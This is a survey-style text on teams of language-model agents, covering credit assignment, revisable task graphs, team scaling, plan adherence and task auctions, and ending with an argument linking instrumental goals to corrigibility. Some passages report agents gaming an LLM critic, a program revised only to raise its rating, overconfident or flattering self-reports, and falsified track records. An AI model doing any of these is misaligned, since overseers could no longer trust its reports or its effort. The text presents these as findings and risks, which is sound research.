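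The method also assumes that agents do not interfere with each other. If they do, for instance when one robot blocks squares that another has to cross, the loss can reach 2TΔ, where T is the number of steps and Δ is the most that one agent's choice of goal can add to the other's costs. With ten steps and a Δ of 3, that is 60, so the guarantee is useful only when interference is slight.

### Credit in teams of language models

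Since 2025, much of the work on credit assignment has concerned language models trained as a team, rather than teams that divide their work through prompts alone. In a typical set-up, one model writes a plan, a second writes the solution, and a program checks the final answer. The simplest training method still gives every message in a run the same score. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that a model that contributes nothing, or does harm, then learns from the same signal as the model that solved the problem. The paper adapts the difference reward to address this, removing one model's contribution while keeping the rest of the team unchanged and measuring how the result changes.

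Replacing a message with an empty one raises the old problem of choosing a default action. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object that a model would rarely read an empty message in normal work. Removing a message therefore measures the value of having that teammate at all. This method ranks alternative messages from one agent correctly, but it shifts all their scores by an amount that differs from agent to agent.

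C3 assigns credit to a message by replacing it with others that the same model might have written and running the rest of the team to the end each time. Suppose the first model writes two plans and the second model attempts four solutions to each. If three solutions to the first plan are right and one to the second, the plans average 0.75 and 0.25. Each plan's credit is its average minus the other's, so the first plan gets 0.5 and the second −0.5. A wrong solution to the first plan counts against the second model, but the plan still gets positive credit. The eight results take 10 messages (two plans and eight solutions), whereas eight separate runs would take 16.

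Castellini and colleagues' requirement of a resettable simulator is easy to meet here if everything the models read is in the written record, because restoring the text up to a given message then restores the whole situation. Chen and colleagues compared C3's rankings of alternative messages with those from a more thorough set of reruns and found a correlation of 0.69. The correlation was only 0.29 for a network trained to predict the messages' value from the same data.

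They then trained a team of two small models five times with each method. On MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, the team scored 82.8 per cent with C3, 74.5 per cent with one score shared by all messages and 69.3 per cent with a predictive network. On easier problems, the three methods scored almost the same. When the models could write longer answers, C3 led the predictive network by only about one point on average across four tests. That comparison used only one trained team per method.

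Other methods rely on a language model's judgement to assign credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one in which a language model reads the whole conversation and assesses each agent's contribution, and another in which it writes a short program to calculate the credit. In *LangMARL* (2026), a central critic explains in ordinary language what each agent contributed, and a second component rewrites the agents' instructions accordingly. These methods need no reruns, but nothing like Wolpert and Tumer's proof applies to them. If the language model misjudges who helped, agents may learn to game it by appearing useful without helping.

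Reruns have limits too. Chen and colleagues split a set of reruns in half and tested whether both halves ranked alternative first messages similarly. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 in a chain of two models, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. In the longest chain, the first message barely affected the final answer, so the alternatives differed too little to rank reliably. Reruns must also start from the same situation, and restoring the text is not enough if one of the models has sent an email or changed a live database. The designer then has to go back to predicting what would have happened otherwise.

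## Fixed and revisable plans in teams of language models

Many developers build teams of language models without training them as teams. They write instructions for several copies of an ordinary model and have one copy divide the work among the others. Each copy is an agent that takes an action, such as editing a file or running a program, reads the result and chooses its next action. The plan for dividing the work is only text, so changing it takes seconds. The developer still has to decide who, if anyone, may change it once the work has started.

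*HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) sorts existing methods by when they settle the plan. In least-to-most prompting, a model lists all the subproblems first and then solves them in order. Plan-and-Act revises the plan after every step, and ADaPT divides a task further only when an agent can't carry it out directly. The lead agent in *Apodex 1.1* (2026) writes its plan on a shared board, which records each subproblem's goal, what it depends on, which agents are working on it and what they have found. The lead must keep its strategy consistent with the board as results come in.

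Every revision uses tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, which developers usually pay for. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that dividing the work more elaborately can also do harm, because the guidance given to a step may not match what the step turns out to need. It concludes that how much to divide a task depends on how uncertain the task is.

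In an early comparison, *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One method wrote a complete plan before starting, while another chose each step after seeing the result of the last. Planning first did better on a set of mathematics problems, by 52 per cent to 45. Choosing step by step did better on short programming problems, by 90 per cent to 82.

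### A task graph that the team can change

Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, ran a more direct test with whole teams. Their system, LATTE, has one lead and four workers, who share a task graph. The graph shows the subtasks, which subtasks must come before others, who is doing each one and how far along it is. A subtask is ready when the team has finished everything it depends on.

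Suppose a team has to clean a data set, draw charts from it, calculate averages and write a report. The charts and averages depend on the cleaning, and the report depends on the charts and averages. Only the cleaning can start at first, so one worker does it while the other three wait. Once the data are clean, two workers can take the charts and the averages. If half the dates turn out to be in another format, the worker drawing the charts can add a task to repair them.

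The rules give the lead and the workers different powers:

| Who may do it | Change to the graph |
|---|---|
| Lead or worker | Add a task |
| Worker | Claim a task that is ready, or mark its own task as finished |
| Lead | Assign a task, or take it back from a worker that is stuck |
| Lead | Mark a task as finished without waiting for the worker to do so |
| Lead | Ask another agent to check finished work |

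These powers match what each agent can see. A worker receives only the description of its own task and the tasks directly before it. The lead sees the whole graph and the team's messages but not the details of anyone's work. A worker therefore learns about the faulty dates first, while the lead can better judge whether an unfinished task is holding up the others.

Idle workers can claim any ready task without waiting for the lead. If two claim the same task, the program gives it to the worker whose claim it processes first. (Other systems have agents bid for tasks instead.) If a worker takes no action for more than four rounds, the program alerts the lead, which can release the task for another worker.

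LATTE's revision rule grants these powers, but it does not let anyone delete a task or make an existing task wait for a new one. In the example, the report would not wait for the date repair, so the worker would also have to add a task to update the report afterwards.

Mieczkowski and colleagues say the lead accepts or rejects the workers' proposals, but their published procedure applies a worker's additions directly, so how much control the lead has over additions is less clear.

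### What happened when the graph was frozen

Mieczkowski and colleagues compared five kinds of team, each with five agents:

- a LATTE team
- a team with a task graph that nobody could change after planning
- a lead and four workers with no task graph
- five equal agents with no lead
- MetaGPT, an older system with fixed roles such as architect and engineer

Each kind of team did each of three tasks ten times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten times with GPT-5.2, for 300 trials in total. In the first task, the agents had to find three planted patterns in the records of 400 employees, where the column names gave no clue to what the columns meant. In the second, they had to find and fix eight bugs in a signal-processing library. In the third, they had to extend a text-processing library by completing two parts and writing six more, all specified in advance.

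| Task | Accuracy, LATTE | Accuracy, frozen graph | Accuracy, lead without a graph | Tokens, LATTE | Tokens, frozen graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 96% | 88% | 94% | 122,000 | 403,000 |
| Debugging | 100% | 44% | 90% | 227,000 | 286,000 |
| Extending a library | 40% | 40% | 23% | 98,000 | 140,000 |
| All three | 79.7% | 57.6% | 70.1% | 148,000 | 297,000 |

Debugging accounts for nearly 19 of the 22 percentage points between LATTE and the frozen graph. This makes sense because a programmer often cannot tell whether a function works until someone has repaired another function it uses, so a lead that lists all the work before anyone has run the tests has to guess. On this task, the frozen graph was much worse than no graph, since the lead and workers without one could respond to each new test result.

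The library task shows the opposite pattern. A graph seems to have helped, because both teams with one reached 40 per cent accuracy, compared with 23 per cent for the lead and workers without one. Being able to change the graph made no difference to accuracy, presumably because the lead already knew which parts the team had to write.

The first two teams differed in more than whether the graph was frozen. In the frozen team, workers also could not claim tasks, the lead could not take a task back from a stuck worker or order a check, and the program no longer added a repair task automatically when a test failed. The loss of automatic repair tasks alone could explain much of the gap in debugging. The experiment therefore measures the combined value of several ways to adapt, and a team that could reassign work but not add tasks might perform anywhere between the two.

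The saving in tokens has a similar problem. The program called on every worker in the frozen team in every round, even those with nothing to do, while LATTE called only on those with work. A frozen team could also call only on workers who have something to do. Initial planning took roughly 15 seconds in both teams, although LATTE's lead began with about four tasks and the other lead with about eight. LATTE's lead was then active in about one more round per run, but its team finished in 9.8 rounds on average, compared with 15.9 for the frozen team.

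LATTE also scored higher than the five equal agents, who averaged 73.9 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. They fixed every bug and were almost as fast as LATTE. Their main weakness was that they overwrote each other's work about 35 times per trial, compared with 4 times in LATTE, and used nearly three times as many tokens. MetaGPT scored only 33.9 per cent, partly because it often put files where its own architect had planned instead of where the task required them. Mieczkowski and colleagues also used the original 2023 version of MetaGPT.

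They list several limits to their results. Planning may not be worthwhile for short tasks that one agent could handle. All three tasks divide fairly naturally into parts, which open-ended reasoning may not. Every team had the same number of agents, and the models are older than the best ones available in late 2026. A stronger lead might write a complete plan more often, so freezing it would do less harm, but stronger workers might also notice more of what a plan had missed.

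### When dividing the work does harm

All of these comparisons are between teams, so they don't show whether one agent would have done as well alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also compares teams with single agents. The expanded 2026 version covers 260 configurations, each with one model working alone or in one kind of team on one of six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The nine models came from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 families.

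Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same total reasoning budget, so each member of a team had less than an agent working alone. In one kind of team, a coordinator assigned work to the others over several rounds and combined the results. In another, the agents worked without contact, and a final step joined their answers. The changes below are relative to the success rate of a single agent.

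| Benchmark | Success of one agent | Change with a coordinator | Change with no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents because one can read company filings while a second follows news about regulation and a third looks at operations, without waiting for each other. On the financial benchmark, teams whose members talked directly to each other did almost as well as those with a coordinator. They did best on web research and office tasks, but gained only 9 and 6 per cent there.

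Every kind of team did worse than one agent at crafting. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. But looking up a recipe takes one step and any agent could see the inventory, so the first two subtasks added messages without saving work.

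The study's results bear on whether to divide the work in the first place. It didn't test whether a coordinator should be free to change its plan. The results also make the LATTE experiment's lack of a single-agent comparison more important, because two of LATTE's three tasks were programming tasks, and all of Kim and colleagues' teams did slightly worse than one agent at repairing software.

Kim and colleagues also estimated that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks, because there is less left to gain and coordination still uses just as many resources. This estimate agreed with the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. If it holds for newer models, teams will help with fewer of these tasks as single agents improve.

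The threshold is only a rough guide. Direct discussion helped with office tasks even though one agent already succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and a coordinator made results worse on command-line tasks even though one agent succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues estimated the threshold from a term in their statistical model, but the term was no longer significant once they allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the configurations held back from the calculation, but its predictions of success rates on a new benchmark were much less reliable.

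With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and fell as more were added. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, used Kimi K2 Turbo for web development tasks and varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 while keeping the set of roles fixed. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but the team's total rose with every increase in size.

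### How errors spread

Kim and Liu (2026) summarised an earlier version of the study in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. They reported that agents working without contact amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. They described this measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, but the full study defines it as an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in each run's record.

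Failure rates differed much less than the amplification figures. A single agent failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks, and a team whose members had no contact with each other failed on 63.0 per cent, or 1.18 times as often. Teams with a coordinator failed on 53.7 per cent, almost the same as a single agent. The amplification figures also did not significantly improve predictions of performance once Kim and colleagues had accounted for the other measures of coordination.

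A coordinator seems to catch certain mistakes. In 24 per cent of cases, agents working without contact left out a relevant fact that they had already established, compared with 8 per cent under a coordinator. But when agents under a coordinator could also talk to each other, failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments rose from 1.8 to 12.4 per cent. Agents without contact were also at a disadvantage because the final step only joined their answers together, whereas a vote might have removed some of the errors.

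### Does a fixed plan stay fixed?

The LATTE experiment could freeze a graph because a program controlled who could change it. Many systems instead put the plan in an agent's instructions and trust the agent to follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow their plans, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, mostly as single agents.

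The model first chose a kind of plan, such as a fixed list or a list it would revise after every step, and wrote one for the task. It then took one action at a time, with access to the plan. A second program, which ignored any extra actions, checked whether the model had carried out every checkable step in the right order.

Agents kept to their plans in only 22 to 27 per cent of runs in a simulated household, 12 to 25 per cent in software repair, and 28 to 45 per cent on a benchmark of recorded web tasks. On a second web benchmark, they did so in 42 to 68 per cent of runs. Agents followed longer plans less often. In the simulated household, they followed 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven.

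The exact percentages are uncertain because judging whether an agent has followed a plan is hard. The program's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, and the judges' agreement with each other was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Departing from a plan can also be sensible, for instance if the agent finds the missing key before it reaches the step for searching the kitchen.

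Oota and colleagues then enforced the plans, using a separate program for each kind. Their comparison of fixed and changing plans is therefore cleaner than LATTE's, though it covers one agent instead of a team. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed with a plan it never revised, then with a plan it could revise after every step.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
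|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household | 55.6, then 63.3 | 55.0, then 66.2 | 51.5, then 55.0 |
| Repairing software | 37.2, then 39.5 | 30.3, then 23.9 | 24.7, then 17.0 |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 37.2, then 38.9 | 36.4, then 31.5 | 29.0, then 36.4 |
| Recorded web tasks (Mind2Web) | 4.8, then 5.3 | 3.6, then 3.2 | 14.7, then 11.4 |

Revising plans helped all three models on the household benchmark, where an agent has to look around before it knows where things are. On the other benchmarks it helped in four of nine cases, and in software repair it made two models clearly worse. Those two may have replaced sound plans with weaker ones, but the study did not establish the cause. DeepSeek gained from revising on every benchmark, but only slightly outside the household one.

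In 11 of the 12 cases, one of two other methods gave the best results. One divided the task into subgoals and gave them to separate workers. The other carried out several complete plans and kept the most promising result, which takes more computing. Oota and colleagues found that the models' own choices among the four methods did no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks. A developer who tests the methods first may therefore do better than one who lets the agent decide.

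Even an enforced plan leaves some choices open. LATTE's frozen graph fixed the list of tasks and who did them, but a worker could change its approach within its own task. A worker assigned to "repair the filter" could try five different repairs, but it could not add a task for someone else if the fault turned out to be in another function.

### Revising between runs

A team can also keep its plan fixed during each run and revise it afterwards. *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a competition in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. The player followed a program that identified the situation, such as a stubborn opponent or the last round, and applied a procedure for it. Between games, GPT-5.5 studied the records, divided situations more finely or changed the procedures, and checked each new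 version before adopting it.

Over 725 rounds of revision, the system both added and dropped ideas. In bargaining, it began consulting a language model during games in round 40 and stopped in round 186. By the end, ordinary code made nearly all the decisions, each in less than a millisecond, whereas a call to a language model took several seconds. Revising the plan between games avoids the main drawback of revising during the work, which is that everyone has to wait while someone reconsiders the plan. However, the system needs many similar games to learn from, and a mistake in the plan lasts until the current game is over.

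The player finished first in the competition, and its ratings rose as the program changed. Fu and colleagues did not run a version that stayed fixed, so they can't say how much the revisions contributed, and they acknowledge that controlled comparisons are needed.

The revisions also closely followed the competition's rating, which rewarded only a player's own payoff and gave no credit for deals that left both sides better off. From round 285, the bargaining program refused any offer before the last round that would leave it with 10 per cent or less, and its final version always opened by asking for 55 per cent. Getting the players to find good deals for both sides would have required changing how they were rated, because GPT-5.5 was revising the program to raise its rating.

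## Auctions for assigning tasks to language models

An agent that divides work among others has to judge which of them can do each part, which is difficult when they run on different models, with different tools and prices. In an auction, each agent bids on the tasks it can do, and the agent dividing the work picks the best bid without knowing beforehand who is good at what. This applies Hayek's argument for prices, with each agent's knowledge of its own abilities as the local information.

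A central program that assigns tasks also needs to understand them. Krishnan and Fradkin's blog post *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)* gives the example of a research question in a chat that began three weeks ago and has since split into several branches. The program would need much of that history to choose a model for the next step, and the agents already working on the problem may have it.

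### From contract nets to artificial economies

Computer scientists proposed bidding for tasks long before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of processors in which any processor with a task, called the task's manager, announces it to the others. The announcement gives the type of task, who may bid, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Idle processors compare the announcements and bid on the one that suits them best. The winning bidder, called the contractor, may split its task and announce the pieces, so a processor can be a contractor for one task and a manager for another. If a contractor fails, its manager announces the task again.

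In Smith's example, a network of sensors tracks vehicles over a large area. Managers need several types of sensor spread across their territory, while each sensor is best assigned to the nearest manager. The bids therefore list the sensors' positions and equipment, not prices. Smith thought the protocol best suited to problems that divide into fairly independent subtasks.

*A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) added prices through a system called WALRAS, in which programs trade goods in an artificial economy. Each program submits a bid listing how much of a good it would buy or sell at every price, and an auction sets the price at which supply equals demand. A new price for one good can change the demand for others, so the programs keep revising their bids until prices settle.

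In one test, two shippers each had to move 10 units of cargo across a small network. Their routes could share one link, where the cost per unit rose with traffic. When the shippers paid the average cost of each link, each sent 2.86 units over the shared link, and the total cost was 1,143. In the cheapest plan, each sends 2.14 units over that link, and the total cost is 1,136. Like Wolpert and Tumer's drivers, each shipper ignored the cost it imposed on the other. Wellman reached the cheapest plan by adding carriers, one for each link, that charged the marginal cost.

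Those carriers had exact formulas for their own costs, but a language model bidding on a programming task has to estimate both its cost and its chance of success.

### What self-knowledge is worth

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) uses a simple model to show what a market could gain from good estimates. The centre gains v if an agent completes a task. A cheap agent costs c and succeeds with probability p, and an expensive agent costs C and succeeds with a higher probability P. Suppose the task is worth 10, the cheap agent costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and the expensive one costs 4 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Their successes are independent.

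| Arrangement | Average net gain | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap agent alone | vp − c | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Dear agent alone | vP − C | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Both at once | v[1 − (1 − p)(1 − P)] − c − C | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Market with informed bidders | p(v − c) + (1 − p)P(v − C) | 4.5 + 2.4 = 6.9 |
| Cheap agent first, dear one if it fails | v[1 − (1 − p)(1 − P)] − c − (1 − p)C | 9 − 3 = 6 |

In the market, each agent finds out before bidding whether it can do this particular task. The centre pays only for success, so an agent that would fail doesn't bid, and one that would succeed bids its cost. The cheap agent wins 50 per cent of the time, for a net gain of 9. The expensive agent wins 40 per cent of the time, for a net gain of 6. In the remaining 10 per cent, neither can do the task, and the centre spends nothing.

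Fradkin and Krishnan prove that such a market never does worse than the first three arrangements. Their proof doesn't cover the last one, which achieves 2 of the market's 2.9 extra points without any self-knowledge. The other 0.9 points are lost to failed attempts. The cheap agent fails in half of all cases, which costs 1 point each time, and in a tenth of all cases the expensive agent fails too, which costs another 4.

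Trying the agents in turn takes longer, and it works only if the centre can detect failure. Software tests catch many faulty repairs, but a wrong answer to a research question may look much like a right one. If the centre never notices that the cheap agent has failed, it never calls the expensive one, and the net gain falls back to 4.

The market also nets only 4 if the agents can predict their average success rates but not which tasks they will solve. The cheap agent's break-even price is then 1/0.5 = 2 per success, and the expensive agent's is 4/0.8 = 5, so the cheap agent wins every auction, whether or not it can do the task.

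### How well six models forecast their own results

Fradkin and Krishnan tested six models on 93 repairs to real open-source software. Before each task, a model read the problem and predicted its chance of solving it in one attempt and how many tokens it would use. Fradkin and Krishnan compared these predictions with actual runs, then used them to simulate auctions. Profits in the table are per task.

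| Model | Stated chance | Success rate | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Profit | Profit with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | $0.006 | $0.385 |
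| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | $0.050 | $0.375 |

The models' success rates ranged from 75 to 81 per cent, while their average stated confidence ranged from 61 to 93 per cent. Every model underestimated its token use, Gemini by a factor of about 30.

In the simulated auctions, a formula turned each model's forecast of its chance of success into a break-even bid. With a $2 penalty for failure, a model that forecast probability p bid (token cost + 2(1 − p))/p. Ignoring token costs, the bid was about $0.22 for a forecast of 90 per cent and $1.33 for 60 per cent. The simulation drew a maximum price at random between $0 and $1 and gave the model the task if its bid was lower, so a model that forecast less than a two-thirds chance of success could never win. GPT-5.2 won only 5 per cent of its auctions, although it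 could solve 81 per cent of the tasks, whereas Gemini won 85 per cent and earned the most.

Each auction had a single bidder, so these results show how well each model priced its work, not which model would have won against the others.

Forecasts need to be accurate for individual tasks, not just on average. If the cheap agent in the worked example forecast a 50 per cent chance of success for every task, its average would be exactly right, but its bids would not help the centre decide which tasks to give it. By a standard measure, only the two Claude models' forecasts were more accurate than forecasting the average success rate every time.

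Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a short record of its results on the other tasks, including its success rate, its usual error in confidence and how far it had underestimated its token use. Average stated confidence rose from 72.7 to 80.6 per cent, close to the actual success rate of 79.0 per cent. The typical token forecast rose from 19 to 25 per cent of actual use. But average profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082, because the record gave a model much more information about its general ability than about the current task.

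Five of the six models were underconfident, whereas other researchers have mostly found overconfidence. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report that some agents predicted 77 per cent success and achieved 22 per cent. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could predict success better than chance. Some of these models became less overconfident after failing.

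Task difficulty may explain part of the contrast. *Blind Spots* (2026) measured models' forecasts of their own success on two sets of command-line tasks. The newer model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell. If models generally adjust their stated confidence too little for difficulty, they will tend to be underconfident on tasks they usually solve and overconfident on tasks they usually fail.

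### Live trials

Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models bid for 50 of the repairs. Each model stated a price and a chance of success, and a program scored each bid by its expected gain minus the expected running cost and a penalty for failure. The penalty rose with stated confidence, to discourage overconfidence. The winner submitted one repair and could not run the tests first. If the repair failed, the program gave the task to a different model for a second and last attempt.

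| Arrangement | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone, with two attempts | 24 |
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Market, with models shown their records | 28 |
| GPT-5.2-pro assigning tasks to the same six models | 27 |

In the first run, the market did better than GPT-5.2 alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). When Fradkin and Krishnan repeated the market run, it solved six fewer tasks, mainly because Gemini kept winning tasks with overconfident bids and then failing. Because two runs of the same market differed this much, the trial can't show whether bidding is better or worse than central assignment. The 28 tasks solved with records are encouraging, but that result is well within the variation between runs.

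Tools mattered more than the method of assignment. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the same tasks when it could run tests and revise its work. In another run with different tools and twice the time limit, it solved 35, but used 321 million tokens, about 55 times as many as the market used.

*Why Coase needs Hayek*, a later post by Krishnan on Strange Loop Canon, compares a market of three models against a single strong model and against a coordinating model. It uses 15 handwritten tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. In the market, the models bid for each task, and the system judged the answer and could pass a failed task to another model. The coordinating model split each task among three workers, had their answers criticised, and then revised the result.

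| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost | Average score on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 | 7.1 |
| Single model | 7.2 | $1.69 | 5.1 |
| Coordinating model | 6.7 | $5.33 | 5.2 |

The market's advantage came from the reasoning tasks, especially a probability problem that only the market solved. It tied with the single model overall, so it must have scored about a point less on the other ten tasks. In 4 of the market's 15 coding runs, no model took the task. The coordinating model did best on a coding task that split neatly into checking inputs, calculating discounts and assembling results.

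Krishnan acknowledges the small sample. With only five problems, one can noticeably change the average. The market could also try another model after a failure, and in the worked example this raises the net gain from 4 to 6 even if nobody can forecast anything. To isolate the value of bidding, an experiment would have to give the single model and the coordinator the same chance to retry.

### Correcting, selecting or learning the bids

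A centre can also correct the forecasts itself. In *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026), a planner divides a problem into steps and asks each model how confident it is about each one. The system adjusts their stated confidence using past results on similar tasks, then weighs it against cost. On 2,000 exam questions it scored 71.9 per cent, compared with 68.1 for the stronger model alone and 69.3 for the best competing method. On a mathematics contest it led by about one problem in 30. On scientific programming it scored 44.4 per cent, slightly below the 45.4 of a method that tries the weaker model first and calls the stronger one if the weaker model's answers disagree with one another.

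*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) relies on selection instead. Each agent gets a fixed bid when it enters. At each step, the agents whose instructions fit the situation compete, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward. Suppose one agent pays 2 to write a plan, and a second pays 3 to act on the plan and earns a reward of 10. The first gains 1 and the second gains 7. The system removes agents that run out of money and creates variations of the rich ones. Agents don't have to estimate their chance of success, but they must still recognise when their instructions apply.

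After training, a group of agents limited to short answers averaged 43.9 per cent on mathematics problems across runs, up from 15.9, and reached 57.0 in its best run. A single agent using the same model without that limit scored 51.9, so the group did worse on average. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market such as the auction, which suggests that the market's rules contributed to the improvement.

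In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), agents learn what to bid from their profits. Each agent buys a partly finished task, works on it and sells it to the next. This needs competition among buyers. Suppose an agent spends 2 on a draft that is worth 10 to the next agent. A sole buyer can bid almost nothing, so the first agent loses money and has no reason to continue. If a rival buyer values the draft at 8, the winner pays about 8 and the first agent gains 6. With identical buyers, competition drives the price up to 10, leaving the buyer no profit and little reason to take part. Gemp and colleagues found that markets between these extremes could keep agents profitable and solve more tasks than central coordination.

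A central planner can learn from experience too. *The Wealth of Agents* (Hanjie, Jimenez and colleagues, 2026) simulated many developers, each building a specialised agent. A coordinator divided the tasks, and a router assigned the parts using the agents' past results and their descriptions, which were often flattering. No specialist alone solved more than 35 per cent of a set of general tasks, but together they solved 70 per cent, 3 percentage points more than the best general-purpose agent. On tasks that needed only web search, such a system could do worse than a single agent and cost more. Combining different abilities can help without an auction when a task needs several of them.

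### AI agents in markets and firms

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers what happens when AI agents trade across the whole economy. If AI shoppers make independent mistakes and each buyer is small, the errors average out and prices still reflect what people want. But if many shoppers are copies of one model, or a seller can manipulate them, the errors may push prices in the same direction. Pricing algorithms have also learned to keep prices above the competitive level, in experiments and in real markets. A task auction with only a few bidders could face the same problem.

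Economists since Ronald Coase have explained the limits on a firm's size partly by the difficulty of coordinating work inside it. Krishnan's post starts from the view that AI will break firms into smaller ones by making it cheaper to deal with outsiders. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which cheaper coordination inside firms causes many specialised firms to give way suddenly to a few large ones operating in many industries. Whether firms shrink or grow may depend on whether the cost of dealing with outsiders falls faster than the cost of coordinating inside the firm.

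AI agents inside a firm may not dislike effort, so managers might not have to watch for shirking. But Hadfield and Koh warn that developers can't be sure what a trained agent is actually optimising, so gaming remains possible. Agents could sign contracts with each other, and reinforcement learning experiments suggest that this improves cooperation. But human contracts rely on shared norms to cover unforeseen cases, and it is unclear how to build agents that can fill those gaps.

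Fradkin and Krishnan suggest weighting bids by each agent's past accuracy and reliability. Between firms, this would require a way to identify agents and stop them from erasing or falsifying their records, which Hadfield and Koh say does not yet exist. They also point out that long records can lead buyers to concentrate on a few agents with good histories. A better newcomer might then never get a first task. Qi and colleagues avoid this by setting each new agent's bid just above those of its rivals, so it wins the first auction it is eligible to enter.

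## Whether subgoals carry the limits set by the whole goal

An auction can specify what an agent should deliver, but not everything it should avoid damaging along the way. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell suggest that many of the missing limits could come from the larger goal a task serves. They also think an AI would be much safer if all its goals carried such limits.

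Their argument uses the common distinction between terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else.

### From a cake to a restaurant

Suppose a cook's only aim in life is to bake one chocolate cake. The cook doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But the cook has no cocoa and has to go out and buy some. A melted oven would now prevent the cake from being baked, and so would eggs broken in the rush to the shop. Because buying cocoa is only a means to the cake, the cook has to do it without ruining anything else the cake needs.

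In a restaurant, the cake is a means to the restaurant's long-term success, which is all the chef cares about. The chef bakes it because a customer has ordered one. Since nobody knows what tomorrow's customers will want, the chef has a reason to spare any ingredient or tool that many dishes need. Other chefs are working too, so the chef should put leftover eggs back where the others will look for them. The chef may even clean a counter that somebody else will use.

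Some resources are useful for almost any goal, which Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Writers on AI risk usually worry that an AI with almost any goal would therefore have a reason to seize money and other resources. Wentworth and Lorell agree that a chef who cared only about one cake might grab all the clean plates, but a chef who bakes for the restaurant also wants the other chefs to have clean plates.

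They go from this chef to a new design for an AI in four steps:

1. An instrumental goal includes the constraint of not making other subgoals of the same whole goal much harder.
2. An agent that can't foresee those other subgoals has to protect whatever most of them would need, such as plates, counter space and money.
3. Agents with quite different top-level goals need many of the same things. An agent that protects them will therefore mostly stay out of everyone's way.
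4. The agent's own top-level goal then matters little, and a designer could leave it out. Every goal the agent had would be of the instrumental kind.

Such an agent would act predictably and let others find out what it was doing. Wentworth and Lorell think this amounts to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In the kitchen example, the restaurant's chef stops baking if the customer cancels the order, but the cook who values the cake for its own sake still has reason to continue. A commenter on the post made the general point that whatever pursues the whole goal must be able to abort and modify the work on its parts.

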